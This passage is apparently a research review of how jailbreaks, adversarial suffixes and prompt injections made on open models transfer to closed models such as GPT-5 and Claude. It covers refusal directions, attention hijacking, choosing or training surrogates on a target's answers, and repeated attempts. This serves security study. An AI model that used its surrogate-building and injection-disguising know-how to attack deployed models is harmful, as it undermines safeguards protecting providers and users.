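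Readable prompts found on open models have transferred more often than gradient-made strings. In *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model drafted prompts, which the researchers then optimised on Qwen2.5 14B. The optimised prompts succeeded in 16% to 26% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23% to 36% on GPT-4.1 and 29% to 44% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of that success may come from the drafting, since the drafted prompts already worked in 16% to 35% of cases on six open models before any optimisation.

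### Why newer closed models resist

Improved safety training is the most natural explanation, and open models give the clearest evidence for it, because no one can add a filter or a quiet fix to a copy a researcher has already downloaded. Huang and colleagues attacked each open model directly with GCG, which succeeded on 34% of requests to Llama 2 but only 2% to Llama 3. Meta's later training must have helped, independently of any secrecy. The protection was specific to the attack, though, since the same researchers' modified version of GCG succeeded on 58% of requests to Llama 3.

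Training may also have changed agents' behavior in ways that happen to block injections, which usually work only if the agent acts without checking with anyone. Hofer and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 often asked the user for more details instead of acting, even when the planted text included an instruction not to ask questions.

The evidence suggests that reasoning before answering protects models only a little, though it gives them more opportunity to notice that something is wrong with a request. GCG did badly on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 even though Luo and Han switched reasoning off in all their targets. In the Qwen family, reasoning lowered the success of injections by about 3 points for task-specific attacks and 7 for universal ones. Huang and colleagues' readable prompts succeeded on 90% of requests to DeepSeek's reasoning model and 80% of requests to its ordinary chat model.

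A company can patch a hosted model without announcing it, which might explain why Zou and colleagues found substantial transfer to GPT-4 in 2023 and Meade and colleagues found little a year later. But patches can't explain the failures on Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, whose weights did not change. Luo and Han's result on GPT-3.5 also fits this explanation poorly, because GCG suffixes still succeeded on 99% of requests, though OpenAI may not have bothered to protect an old model. The later studies all made new suffixes, so a block on the strings published in 2023 can't explain their low success rates.

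Filters outside the model probably account for some of the resistance. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's service rejected some of their prompts to o1 before the model saw them, and they expected higher success rates without this filtering. They also tested two open models protected by Circuit Breakers, the training method that interrupts harmful output. Unreadable strings succeeded more often than readable prompts on both, by 74% to 46% on the protected Llama 3 and 90% to 56% on the protected Mistral. On GPT-4o the order reversed, with 22% for unreadable strings and 76% for readable prompts. A filter that looks for gibberish would produce this pattern, but so would training GPT-4o to refuse strange-looking requests, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues also list filters among the possible reasons for lower rates on closed models, along with differences in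 scale and training, and say they did not separate these causes.

The last possibility is that the attacks are weak, and stronger ones would make the targets look less robust. GCG often fails on the model it is attacking. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, choosing replacement tokens at random worked at least as well as choosing them by gradient, succeeding about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the gradient. If the gradient contributes so little, the search may be finding only the easiest weaknesses, and these could be specific to a small model.

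However, a stronger search would not necessarily transfer better. *AnchorRep* (2026) made suffixes on Mistral 7B and found that the poorly optimised ones worked on new requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the well-optimised ones. That experiment used only one model, but Wu and colleagues saw something similar between models. Of their two versions of optimised prompts, the one that did worse on the surrogate did better on every target they transferred it to, which, like the *AnchorRep* result, looks like overfitting.

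Weak optimisation also can't explain the low rates on GPT-5, because Hofer and colleagues kept only injections that worked on the surrogate, and these still worked on other Qwen models. They also cite a large public competition, reported by Dziemian and colleagues in 2026, in which 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen failed on every closed model. The gap therefore isn't limited to strings optimised with gradients. Size alone doesn't explain it either, because attacks made on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters worked on one with 235 billion.

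The attacks that still transfer seem to need a surrogate related to the target. Hofer and colleagues used only one surrogate, and note that optimising on several at once might raise success rates on other companies' models.

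## Which open models make good surrogates for a closed language model

Prompt injections made on a small Qwen model kept much of their effect on far larger Qwen models but almost none on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of surrogate therefore seems to matter a great deal, and an attacker would want to know in advance which open model to use. Some researchers have examined what a successful adversarial suffix changes inside a model, and others have measured how similar pairs of models are. Both methods require the target's weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models standing in for closed targets.

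### The refusal direction

While a language model reads a request, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list at every layer. These numbers are its *activations*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on one direction in these lists, which they calculated by subtraction:

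r = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

They used 128 requests of each kind. The averages differ from layer to layer, so they computed many candidates for each model and kept the one that controlled refusal best without otherwise changing the model's behaviour much.

The researchers tested this *refusal direction* in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed the component of the activations along this direction. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

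Developers had trained some of the 13 models with preference optimisation (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma) and had only fine-tuned others (Qwen and Yi). Meade and colleagues had found that suffixes transferred mostly to models that were only fine-tuned. Both kinds have a refusal direction, so the difference in robustness probably lies in how easily text can move the activations along it.

Arditi and colleagues also examined one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. Harmful requests produced activations that aligned strongly with the refusal direction r, even when the researchers appended random text as long as the suffix. When they appended the suffix instead, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests.

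Each model has its own refusal direction, often with a different number of dimensions, so an attacker can't copy r from a surrogate and use it on a closed model. Gupta and colleagues argue that two models can store the same information in different coordinates, so copying r would be little use even if the dimensions matched. A suffix, however, is ordinary text that each model processes in its own way. It transfers if it happens to move each model's activations away from that model's refusal direction.

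### What a successful suffix changes

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on a much larger scale, with four open models. For each model, they used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, giving 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

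They measured three properties of each combination. Here a is the model's activations on the request alone, and a′ is its activations on the request with the suffix.

- The request's *refusal activation* is a · r, which shows how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- The suffix's *push* is a · r − a′ · r, which shows how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal.
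- The *sideways shift* is the length of the part of a′ − a that is at right angles to r.

Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers, the refusal direction r is (1, 0), and the model refuses whenever the first number is above 2. A request that produces (4, 1) has a refusal activation of 4. If a suffix changes the activations to (1, 3), its push is 3 and its sideways shift is 2, and the model answers. If another request produces (6, 1), the same push lowers the first number only to 3, and the model still refuses. This difference between requests would help explain why Zou and colleagues' suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests.

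The table gives the effect of each property, with all three estimated together. Each number is the change in the log-odds of success when that property rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages. A negative number means success becomes less likely. The last row instead gives the share of the variation in success that the three properties and their interactions explain.

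| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.2 1B | Suffixes from Llama 3.2 tried on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal activation of the request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Push of the suffix | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% |

For a typical request and suffix on Qwen, the fitted chance of success rises from about 3% with an average push to 39% with a push one standard deviation above average. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises it only from about 0.14% to 0.41%.

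Push was the strongest predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where the request mattered more than the suffix. Vicuna's refusal activation varied most from one request to another, and it answered some harmful requests with no suffix at all. Considered alone, a larger sideways shift went with more success on all four models, but when the researchers took push into account, the effect shrank and reversed on Vicuna and Llama 2. Strong suffixes may move the activations a long way in every direction.

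A suffix made for one request was slightly more likely to work on requests with a similar meaning, but similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success on any model. So if a suffix fails on a request, making a new one for a similar request probably won't help much more than making one for a request on a different subject.

These are mostly correlations, but Ball and colleagues also ran two small experiments to test whether changing the properties changed the outcome. First, they changed GCG's objective on Llama 3.2 to reward a larger push. The average success rate across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but stronger rewards lowered it to about 1%. Second, they had Vicuna reword the requests. Versions with higher refusal activation were harder to break on Qwen and Llama 3.2, but the correlations were only −0.08 and −0.18, or less than 1% and about 3%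 of the variation. Push and refusal activation therefore seem to have some causal effect, but changing them achieved much less than the table might suggest.

Both experiments tested transfer between requests on a single model. The evidence on transfer between models comes from only one pair, and the reverse direction, from Qwen to Llama 3.2, produced too few successes to analyse. An attacker also can't measure r or any of the three properties on a closed model. They can measure a suffix's push on the surrogate and hope the target responds similarly to the same text.

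### Suffixes that capture the model's attention

All these models are transformers, which move information between tokens through *attention*. At each layer, every token's activations receive a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. Chat models also wrap each user message in fixed marker text. The last few markers come just before the answer, and the information they receive from the message strongly affects how the answer starts.

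*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found that GCG suffixes work mainly by sending information directly to the final markers before the model's answer. When the researchers blocked this flow in 1,000 successful jailbreaks on Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of them failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes only occasionally had this effect. With the direct flow blocked, most jailbreaks failed even when the researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the model's answer, so the suffix does more than produce those first words. The researchers also paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests. Copying the successful attack's attention results at the final markers into the failed one usually made it work.

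The researchers then measured how much of the information reaching the last marker came from the suffix and how much from the request. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the harmful request's contribution shrank towards zero. Arditi and colleagues had seen something similar with their single suffix on Qwen 1.8B, where the parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction attended to the suffix instead of the harmful request. Suffixes may therefore push activations away from refusal by leaving the final markers with too little information from the harmful request to trigger it.

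Suffixes that dominated the markers more also worked on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes. The relationship held even in a sample of attacks that the model had refused, so the dominance is not just a by-product of success.

Reducing the dominance also made the attacks less effective. The researchers assembled 1,500 jailbreak prompts for each of three models and weakened the strongest 1% of the links from the user's message to the final markers. The success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the correlation that the dominance helps the attacks succeed, but it applies only to GCG suffixes. The handwritten jailbreak dominated the markers less, so the same change might do less against it.

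In that study, a "universal" suffix is one that works on many requests to one model, but a suffix that dominates one model's attention may often not dominate another's. Lin (2025) argues in the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that text jailbreaks overfit the model used to make them. A jailbreak leads that model to misread the intent of a request, but its effect on another model is unreliable. Lin tested transfer from Llama 2 7B Chat to the 13B version.

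### Similar models and strong jailbreaks

Whether a suffix transfers depends only partly on its effect inside the surrogate, since the target also has to respond in the same way. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 published jailbreak methods, including role play, encoded text and a few suffixes, to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in all.

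A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. Angell and colleagues defined a prompt's *strength* on the surrogate as the average score of its ten answers. They counted the prompt as a success on the target if the best of its ten answers there scored at least 0.5. The distinction matters because, for nearly one prompt in five, the same model's ten answers ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest. A single answer would therefore often have been misleading.

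To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at a layer about four fifths of the way through each model. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The similarity score is the number of these neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either. If two models agree on 60 of every 100 neighbours, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. Two unrelated sets of neighbours would share about one in 100 by chance, for a score of about 0.005. Pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5.

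This measure doesn't depend on the coordinates in which a model stores information, so it is suitable for studying attacks on text. Using harmless prompts also keeps it from simply reflecting whether two models refuse the same requests.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on the surrogate predicted its success on the target. They used AUROC, the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a random prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the surrogate predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the surrogate than every failed one.

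An attack's strength on the surrogate predicted its success on the target better when the two models were more similar. Prediction was never poor for highly similar pairs. It varied widely for less similar pairs and was sometimes good, so high similarity seems to be sufficient for good prediction but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the researchers take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. However, only six of the 20 models were that large, three of them Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and the 15 pairs they form are too few to say much about scale.

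A high AUROC can occur with a low transfer rate. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target and they were the ten strongest on the surrogate, the AUROC would be 1 but the transfer rate would be tiny. The result is still useful to an attacker who wants to test many candidates privately and send only the most promising to the target. It implies that the number of tries the provider sees depends partly on how closely the surrogate resembles the provider's model.

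The finding that stronger prompts transfer better appears to conflict with earlier evidence of overfitting, in which suffixes optimised for longer transferred worse. The difference may lie in what was measured. GCG lowers a loss based on the probability of a compliant opening, whereas strength here is the average quality of complete harmful answers. A suffix could make the opening almost certain and still produce poor answers. Angell and colleagues also mostly compared ready-made prompts not fitted to the surrogate, so a prompt's strength on the surrogate was less likely to come from exploiting that model's peculiarities. Some conflict remains, because Wu and colleagues had found that the version of their prompts with the lower success rate on the surrogate did better on every target.

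### Surrogates that imitate the target

The comparisons between models show only a correlation. Similar models might be vulnerable to the same prompts because their developers used similar training data or safety training, not because their activations are alike. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change the similarity by training a surrogate on a target's answers to harmless questions, then tested how well jailbreaks transferred from the surrogate.

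They did this for three pairs of open models, and the two models in each pair came from different families. The surrogate became more similar to the target in every pair. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to sharing about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate also worked better on the target than before. This was true of both the published collection and new suffixes that the researchers made on the trained surrogate.

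The method resembles Papernot and colleagues' attack on image classifiers, which used the target's labels as training data. But here the training answers had nothing to do with the behaviour the attacker wanted to break. A provider looking for harmful requests would see nothing unusual in the questions, though it might notice a customer collecting answers in bulk.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation, since only the surrogate changed while the target and the published jailbreaks stayed the same. It doesn't prove that similarity caused the improvement, because training on another model's answers changes much else about a model. Similarity also jumped early in training and then levelled off, which did not closely match the rise in transfer. The researchers suggest that measuring similarity at one layer misses part of what determines the model's behaviour. The experiment used only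 three pairs, all with open targets, so the size of the effect on a commercial model is unknown.

The experiment gives some direct support to the general principle behind Zou and colleagues' guess that Vicuna was a good surrogate for GPT-3.5 because it was partly an imitation of it. Their explanation of the 2023 results is still a guess, partly because GPT-3.5 seems to have been an easy target for any surrogate. Huang and colleagues' unreadable strings also worked on most requests to GPT-3.5, although they came from Llama 3, which was not an imitation of ChatGPT in the way Vicuna was. Ball and colleagues' study doesn't settle the matter, because it used Vicuna only as a target.

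Testing whether imitating a closed model makes a better surrogate for it would require imitations of at least two closed models, each tried against both. Suppose suffixes from a GPT-3.5 imitation succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 10% of requests to Claude, while suffixes from a Claude imitation succeeded on 40% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 25% of requests to Claude. GPT-3.5 would be the easier target in both cases, but each imitation would do better than the other against the model it copied. Without the second imitation, the 50% and 10% results might only mean that Claude is harder to attack.

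### Families and successive generations

Training a surrogate may be unnecessary if a model from the target's family is already available. In a control experiment, Angell and colleagues trained one member of a model family on the answers of another and found that the similarity between the two hardly changed. They expected this, because developers often train the smaller models in a family on the larger ones' answers or on the same data, so the models may already be about as similar as this kind of training can make them.

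However, attacks don't always transfer between models in the same family. Injections transferred from Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model to one with 235 billion, but Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat were poor surrogates for each other. Transfer is most reliable between models that started from the same weights. Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts transferred between such models, as did some of Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images.

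Successive generations of a model family are more loosely related. Mitra (2026), in *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, tested how attacks transfer between four generations of Google's Gemma. The study used a gradient-free evolutionary search, which repeatedly altered prompts and kept the ones that worked best for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times on each generation, then sent every kept prompt to the other generations, including prompts that had failed on the model they came from.

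| Model attacked | Prompts evolved on that model | Prompts evolved on other generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters) | 59% | 49–52% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 69% | 44–46% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 34% | 14–18% |

The success rate of transferred prompts depended mainly on the target model. Prompts from Gemma 1, 2 and 4 succeeded on Gemma 3 in 45.5%, 44.5% and 45.5% of attempts, although the Gemma 4 prompts had succeeded in only 34% of attempts on Gemma 4 itself. Neighbouring generations were no better surrogates than distant ones, and Gemma 4 resisted prompts from all three predecessors about equally.

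These figures may be weak evidence of transfer. Mitra also sent the harmful requests without evolved prompts and found that the search had added only 7 to 14 percentage points to the success rate on each model. By subtraction, the plain requests succeeded on about 20% to 27% of attempts on Gemma 4 and 55% to 62% on Gemma 3, more often than the transferred prompts did. The two tests used different mixes of requests, so the comparison is rough. But the high rates on Gemma 3 seem mostly due to how readily it complied, rather than to weaknesses that an attacker could find by studying Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

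The judge is another source of doubt. Mitra used a small language model to score the answers and checked 52 of them with a larger one. The two agreed on 96% of refusals but only weakly on which answers were harmful. The larger model rated half of the copyright answers harmful, while the smaller one rated all of them harmful. The general ranking of the generations may still hold, but the percentages are probably too high.

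### Stronger and weaker models

Ball and colleagues noticed that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 was harder to jailbreak even though it had 1 billion parameters to Qwen's 3 billion, so a larger model is not always more resistant.

Differences in the push needed to break each model could explain why suffixes transfer better from a stronger model to a weaker one than the reverse. Suppose a suffix needs a push of 5 to break the stronger model and 3 to break the weaker one, and each suffix has about the same push on both. Every suffix that breaks the stronger model then also breaks the weaker one. But a search on the weaker model can stop at a push of 3.5 or 4, which is too small to break the stronger one. Real suffixes don't have the same push on every model, so this describes a tendency at most.

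Other studies give some support for this tendency. Among image classifiers, Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models, which were harder to attack directly, were better surrogates on average, and adversarially trained classifiers have also been good surrogates. For language models, the clearest evidence is from the prompt-injection competition that Hofer and colleagues cite, in which none of the 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen worked on any closed model. If each attack independently had a 3% chance of working on a given closed model, all 95 would fail only about 6% of the time, so the true rate for attacks like these was probably below 3%. The attacks may have resembled each other, which would make the estimate less certain. To show an asymmetry, researchers would also need to know how often attacks that beat the closed models worked on Qwen.

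Another explanation for the pattern is that weak models are easy to break with suffixes from almost any source, so attacks appear to transfer "down" to them even if the surrogate's strength makes no difference. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing a strong and a weak surrogate on the same target. In Mitra's results, prompts from Gemma 4, the stronger surrogate, did no better on Gemma 3 than prompts from Gemma 1. But those prompts came from a different kind of search, and many hadn't worked on their source model, so they are not a good test of the push explanation. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair of models, so their results can't distinguish the explanations either.

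Robust surrogates may give better suffixes, but they give fewer of them. Ordinary GCG seldom broke Llama 3 or Llama 2 13B Chat, for example. An attacker therefore wants a surrogate that resists attack enough to rule out weak suffixes but not so much that the search finds nothing. Which models fit depends on the attack. Huang and colleagues' modified version of GCG broke Llama 3 far more often than ordinary GCG and transferred better to GPT-4o, but it is unclear how much of the transfer came from Llama 3's resistance and how much from the better search.

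### Open models from the makers of closed ones

Some companies publish open models alongside their closed ones. Google, for example, says its open Gemma models are based on the research and technology behind Gemini. If related models make better surrogates, such a release could make the company's closed model easier to attack, not just the open one.

How much a company's open model helps an attacker against its closed model probably depends on what the two share. The evidence is strongest for shared starting weights, so a company would take the greatest risk by publishing an early or smaller version of its closed model, or one it had trained further from the same point. Shared training data or methods might matter less, since attacks carry over unevenly within model families. A company might also train its open model on its closed model's answers to make it more capable. That would resemble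 how Angell and colleagues deliberately trained a surrogate, and would save an attacker from having to do it.

None of these studies tested whether attacks made on a company's open model work better on its closed model than on other companies' models. Hofer and colleagues' universal injections worked somewhat more often on Gemini 2.5 Flash than on GPT-5, but they were made on Alibaba's Qwen, not on Google's open model, Gemma. The most direct test would be to make attacks on Gemma and on an unrelated open model of similar robustness, then try both sets on Gemini and on a competitor's model. Without the competitor's model, a high success rate on Gemini might just mean that Gemini is easy to attack.

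A developer that holds the weights of both an open and a closed model can learn more than outsiders can. Before releasing the open model, it can compute how similar the two are and check which attacks on the open model also work on the closed one. If many do, it could change the open model's training or strengthen the closed model before the release.

Even if every model were closed, customers could still create related surrogates by training models on a closed model's answers, as Vicuna's developers did.

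## What withheld weights still protect

A company that keeps a model's weights private denies outsiders its gradients, the chance to test attacks on it unobserved, and knowledge of the filters around it. An attacker can make up for some of this with a surrogate, but editing the surrogate does not change the closed model. Someone who holds a model's weights can edit the model itself instead of looking for an input that misleads it, as Arditi and colleagues did when they removed the refusal direction from 13 open chat models.

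### What a surrogate gives back

A surrogate's gradient can replace the target's only as far as the two gradients agree. Partial agreement is often enough for attacks that use pictures. In several tests, changes computed on public image encoders made GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 misdescribe most of the pictures. Gradients seem to matter less for text. When Hofer and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B, random token choices worked at least as well as choices guided by GCG's gradient. If the gradient helps so little on the model it comes from, hiding it probably isn't the main reason closed models resist adversarial suffixes.

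An attacker can also run unlimited private tests on a surrogate, but these help only if success on the surrogate predicts success on the target. Angell and colleagues found that it does for similar language models, whereas almost no injections carried over between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.

Transfer helps an attacker least against the filters a provider can run on requests before they reach the model and on answers before they reach the user. A downloaded model doesn't include these filters. An attacker can guess that they resemble public guard models and test against those, but can confirm the guess only by sending inputs to the service, where a refusal often doesn't show whether the model or a filter produced it.

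### Three routes compared

Hofer and colleagues tested three attack routes on the same 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with the same program checking the outcome. The first used GCG with the target's weights. The second used GCG on open models and sent the resulting injections to GPT-5. The third, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), needs only query access to the target. In TAP, one language model writes injections, another scores how the agent responds, and the search keeps and revises the best ones. For each route, the researchers ran four separate searches and tried each resulting injection six times. The table's figures are for universal injections, but the two transfer rates also hold for task-specific ones.

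| Route | Target | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with the target's weights | Qwen3-4B | 24.1% |
| TAP, querying the target | Qwen3-4B | 45.2% |
| GCG injections made on open models | GPT-5 | under 1% |
| GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B (20 combinations) | GPT-5 | under 2% |
| TAP, querying the target | GPT-5 | 4.7% |

Most of the drop from 24.1% to under 1% probably comes from GPT-5 being harder to attack by any route. TAP had the same access to both models, and its success rate fell by a factor of almost ten. If GCG's success rate with GPT-5's weights fell by the same factor, it would be about 2.5%, compared with under 1% for the transferred injections. On this rough estimate, withholding the weights cut GCG's success rate by a further factor of at least 2.5. The estimate assumes that a stronger model reduces both methods' success rates by the same factor, which nobody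 without GPT-5's weights can check.

TAP may have beaten the transferred injections because it is a different method, because it got feedback from GPT-5, or both. Separating these explanations would require sending GPT-5 the injections TAP made on Qwen, but the researchers tested transfer only for GCG. TAP's Qwen injections would probably have done badly on GPT-5. Against Qwen, TAP often succeeded at once with text that claimed authority and told the agent to abandon its task. GPT-5 tended to ignore such orders, and the injections that worked on it looked like ordinary content in the document it was reading. A search on Qwen would probably have stopped before finding these subtler injections.

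An attacker who relies on this feedback exposes the search to the provider. Each round of a universal TAP search could test up to 24 candidates on 18 combinations, or 432 runs of the agent, and a search could last five rounds. The attacker also needs a capable model to write the injections. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, universal success on GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Safety-trained models sometimes refused to write injections, and a few returned injections that warned the agent not to trust them. None of the universal injections worked on GPT-5 in the travel-booking workplace, which the researchers had left out of the search.

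Direct attacks also do better than transferred ones for jailbreaks. In Luo and Han's tests on GPT-4o, the best of five attacks built on open models succeeded on 16% of requests within 15 tries, while the best handwritten template, which disguised the request as another kind of task, succeeded on 98% within 36 tries. The extra tries explain little of the difference, since sending the plain request 36 times worked for only 8%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the best template reached 60%, compared with 44% for one open-model attack and 5% or less for the other four. Anyone with an account can use such templates without a surrogate model.

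### How much repetition adds

An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if it is easy to repeat. Suppose an attacker has a hundred strings, each of which makes a closed model comply with 2% of harmful requests. If the successes are independent, the chance that at least one string works on a given request is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the strings all work on the same requests, the attacker still succeeds on only 2% of requests.

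The result between these extremes depends on how much requests differ in difficulty. If a fifth of requests can each be broken by one string in ten, and the rest by none, each string succeeds 2% of the time on average, and a hundred strings break 20% of requests. If only 4% of requests can be broken, each by half the strings, the average is again 2%, but a hundred strings break 4% of requests. With more strings, the share of requests broken approaches the share that can be broken.

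Results from two of the studies can be compared with what independent runs would produce. Hofer and colleagues report that universal TAP broke 30% of the combinations on GPT-5 within four attempts. Four single runs, each with a 4.7% success rate, could break at most 18.8%, so an attempt apparently includes all six runs of an injection, for a total of 24 runs. Luo and Han sent the same plain requests 5 times and 80 times.

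| Test | Short series | Long series | Expected if tries were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal TAP on GPT-5 | 4.7% in one run | 24 runs | 68% | 30% |
| Task-specific TAP on GPT-5 | 4.5% in one run | 24 runs | 67% | about 14% |
| Plain request to GPT-4o | 7% in 5 tries | 80 tries | 69% | 11% |
| Plain request to Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% in 5 tries | 80 tries | 56% | 9% |

In every row the measured figure is closer to the figure for the short series than to the figure for independence. Zou and colleagues' suffixes show the same tendency more weakly on GPT-4. Huang and colleagues' 50 ordinary GCG suffixes overlapped completely on GPT-4o, but that result comes from a single broken request, and they overlapped much less on GPT-3.5.

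For recent models, then, a hundred strings that each succeed 2% of the time would probably break well under half of all requests. Trying more strings helps more when they are of different kinds. This may be why universal TAP, whose separate searches had to find injections for many tasks, covered about twice as many combinations as the task-specific version at nearly the same success rate per run. Later tries may also be less likely to succeed than earlier ones, because, as Luo and Han note, a provider may apply stricter filters to an account it has flagged for repeated violations.

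### Predicting success on one target

Some attackers can't risk repeated failures and need to know beforehand whether an input will work. Katzir and Elovici give the example of state-sponsored spies, who may prepare an operation for months or years and would abandon a method that could expose them. In their first experiment, with digits, success depended mostly on the picture. Success looked harder to predict in three later experiments.

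They first repeated the test with photographs from CIFAR-10 and 100 target networks of the same design. An altered photograph fooled 36% of the targets on average, compared with 8% for the digits. Success rates again varied less among alterations of one photograph than across photographs, but the variation within a photograph was now substantial, with a standard deviation of 0.19 compared with 0.45 overall. Alterations of one photograph could also fool different sets of targets. So a second version may work where the first failed, but the attacker can't tell which version will fool the target.

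Katzir and Elovici next made matching sets of altered photographs on two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights, then checked whether the two versions of each photograph had the same result on each target. They did in 80% of cases, but mostly because both failed. Among photographs that fooled at least one target, agreement was only 27%. Leaving out the complete failures removes only cases of agreement, so the 27% somewhat exaggerates the unpredictability. Still, what an attacker learns from testing on a single surrogate partly reflects that surrogate's random starting weights.

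In the last experiment, the attacker didn't know what type of model the target was. Digits altered using a neural network fooled 74% of random forests on average, but only 8% of neural networks. The share of forests a digit fooled had a correlation of only 0.24 with the share of networks it fooled, so an attacker who used a collection of networks to pick the most promising digits would have learned little about which ones fooled the forests.

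The experiments don't fully support Katzir and Elovici's dismissal of the threat, because all of them used changes that barely fooled the surrogate. A larger change or a varied ensemble of surrogates should make success more predictable, and Angell and colleagues' results suggest that testing an attack on a surrogate first works better when the surrogate and target are similar language models. But Katzir and Elovici are probably right about an attacker who has only one attempt at an unfamiliar system.

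### Training on attacks made on other models

Ordinary adversarial training left image classifiers open to attacks made on surrogate models. Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced this to the one-step attacks that developers used in training because they are fast. They found that a classifier trained this way masks its gradient instead of becoming robust. The classifier distorts its loss close to each picture, so the one-step formula produces only weak attacks to train on.

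Their remedy was to add examples made on other models, whose gradients the new classifier can't distort. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the procedure:

1. The developer trains a few other classifiers with different settings.
2. They compute one-step attacks on each of these for every training picture.
3. They train the new classifier on the results.

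The procedure also saves time, because much of the work of making adversarial examples no longer depends on the model in training. It made ImageNet models strongly robust to transferred attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues' best model won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes this as protection against one-step attacks, which is narrower than protection against transfer in general. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) gives as a drawback that the developer has to train the other models first. It reports that taking adversarial examples from earlier stages of the same model's training produced more robust classifiers. By 2019 researchers were also designing attacks, such as translation-invariant ones, specifically to transfer to defended classifiers.

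### Rejecting suspicious pictures

A classifier can also decline to answer. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) first tested a "blind" attacker, who never queries the target and has only 100 labelled digits to train a surrogate. By changing up to 10% of the pixels, this attacker made an ordinary network output a wrong digit of the attacker's choice 66% of the time.

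To stop attacks from transferring, researchers added a label meaning "invalid" and trained the classifier to apply it to altered pictures. Small changes deserve less suspicion than large ones, because ordinary pictures vary too. The researchers therefore measured how much change it usually takes to fool the classifier. If 30% of successful attacks needed less change than a given training picture had received, that picture's training label gave "invalid" a probability of 30%.

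No transferred attack fooled the new digit classifier. On traffic signs, the success rate was near zero for attacks that changed a few pixels and under 10% for attacks that spread small changes over the whole picture. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed, going from 99.35% to 99.46% for digits and from 97.77% to 97.37% for signs. Querying the classifier to build a better surrogate didn't help much either, because the classifier labeled most of the altered pictures "invalid".

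The weak point is that medium-sized changes to the traffic signs sometimes led to a wrong label. Hosseini and colleagues also count a rejection as a failed attack. That is reasonable for a medical test that a doctor can repeat, or a car that can hand control to its driver, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt a system would be satisfied with rejections. Commercial assistants also reject inputs when they refuse to describe altered pictures, as Bing Chat often did.

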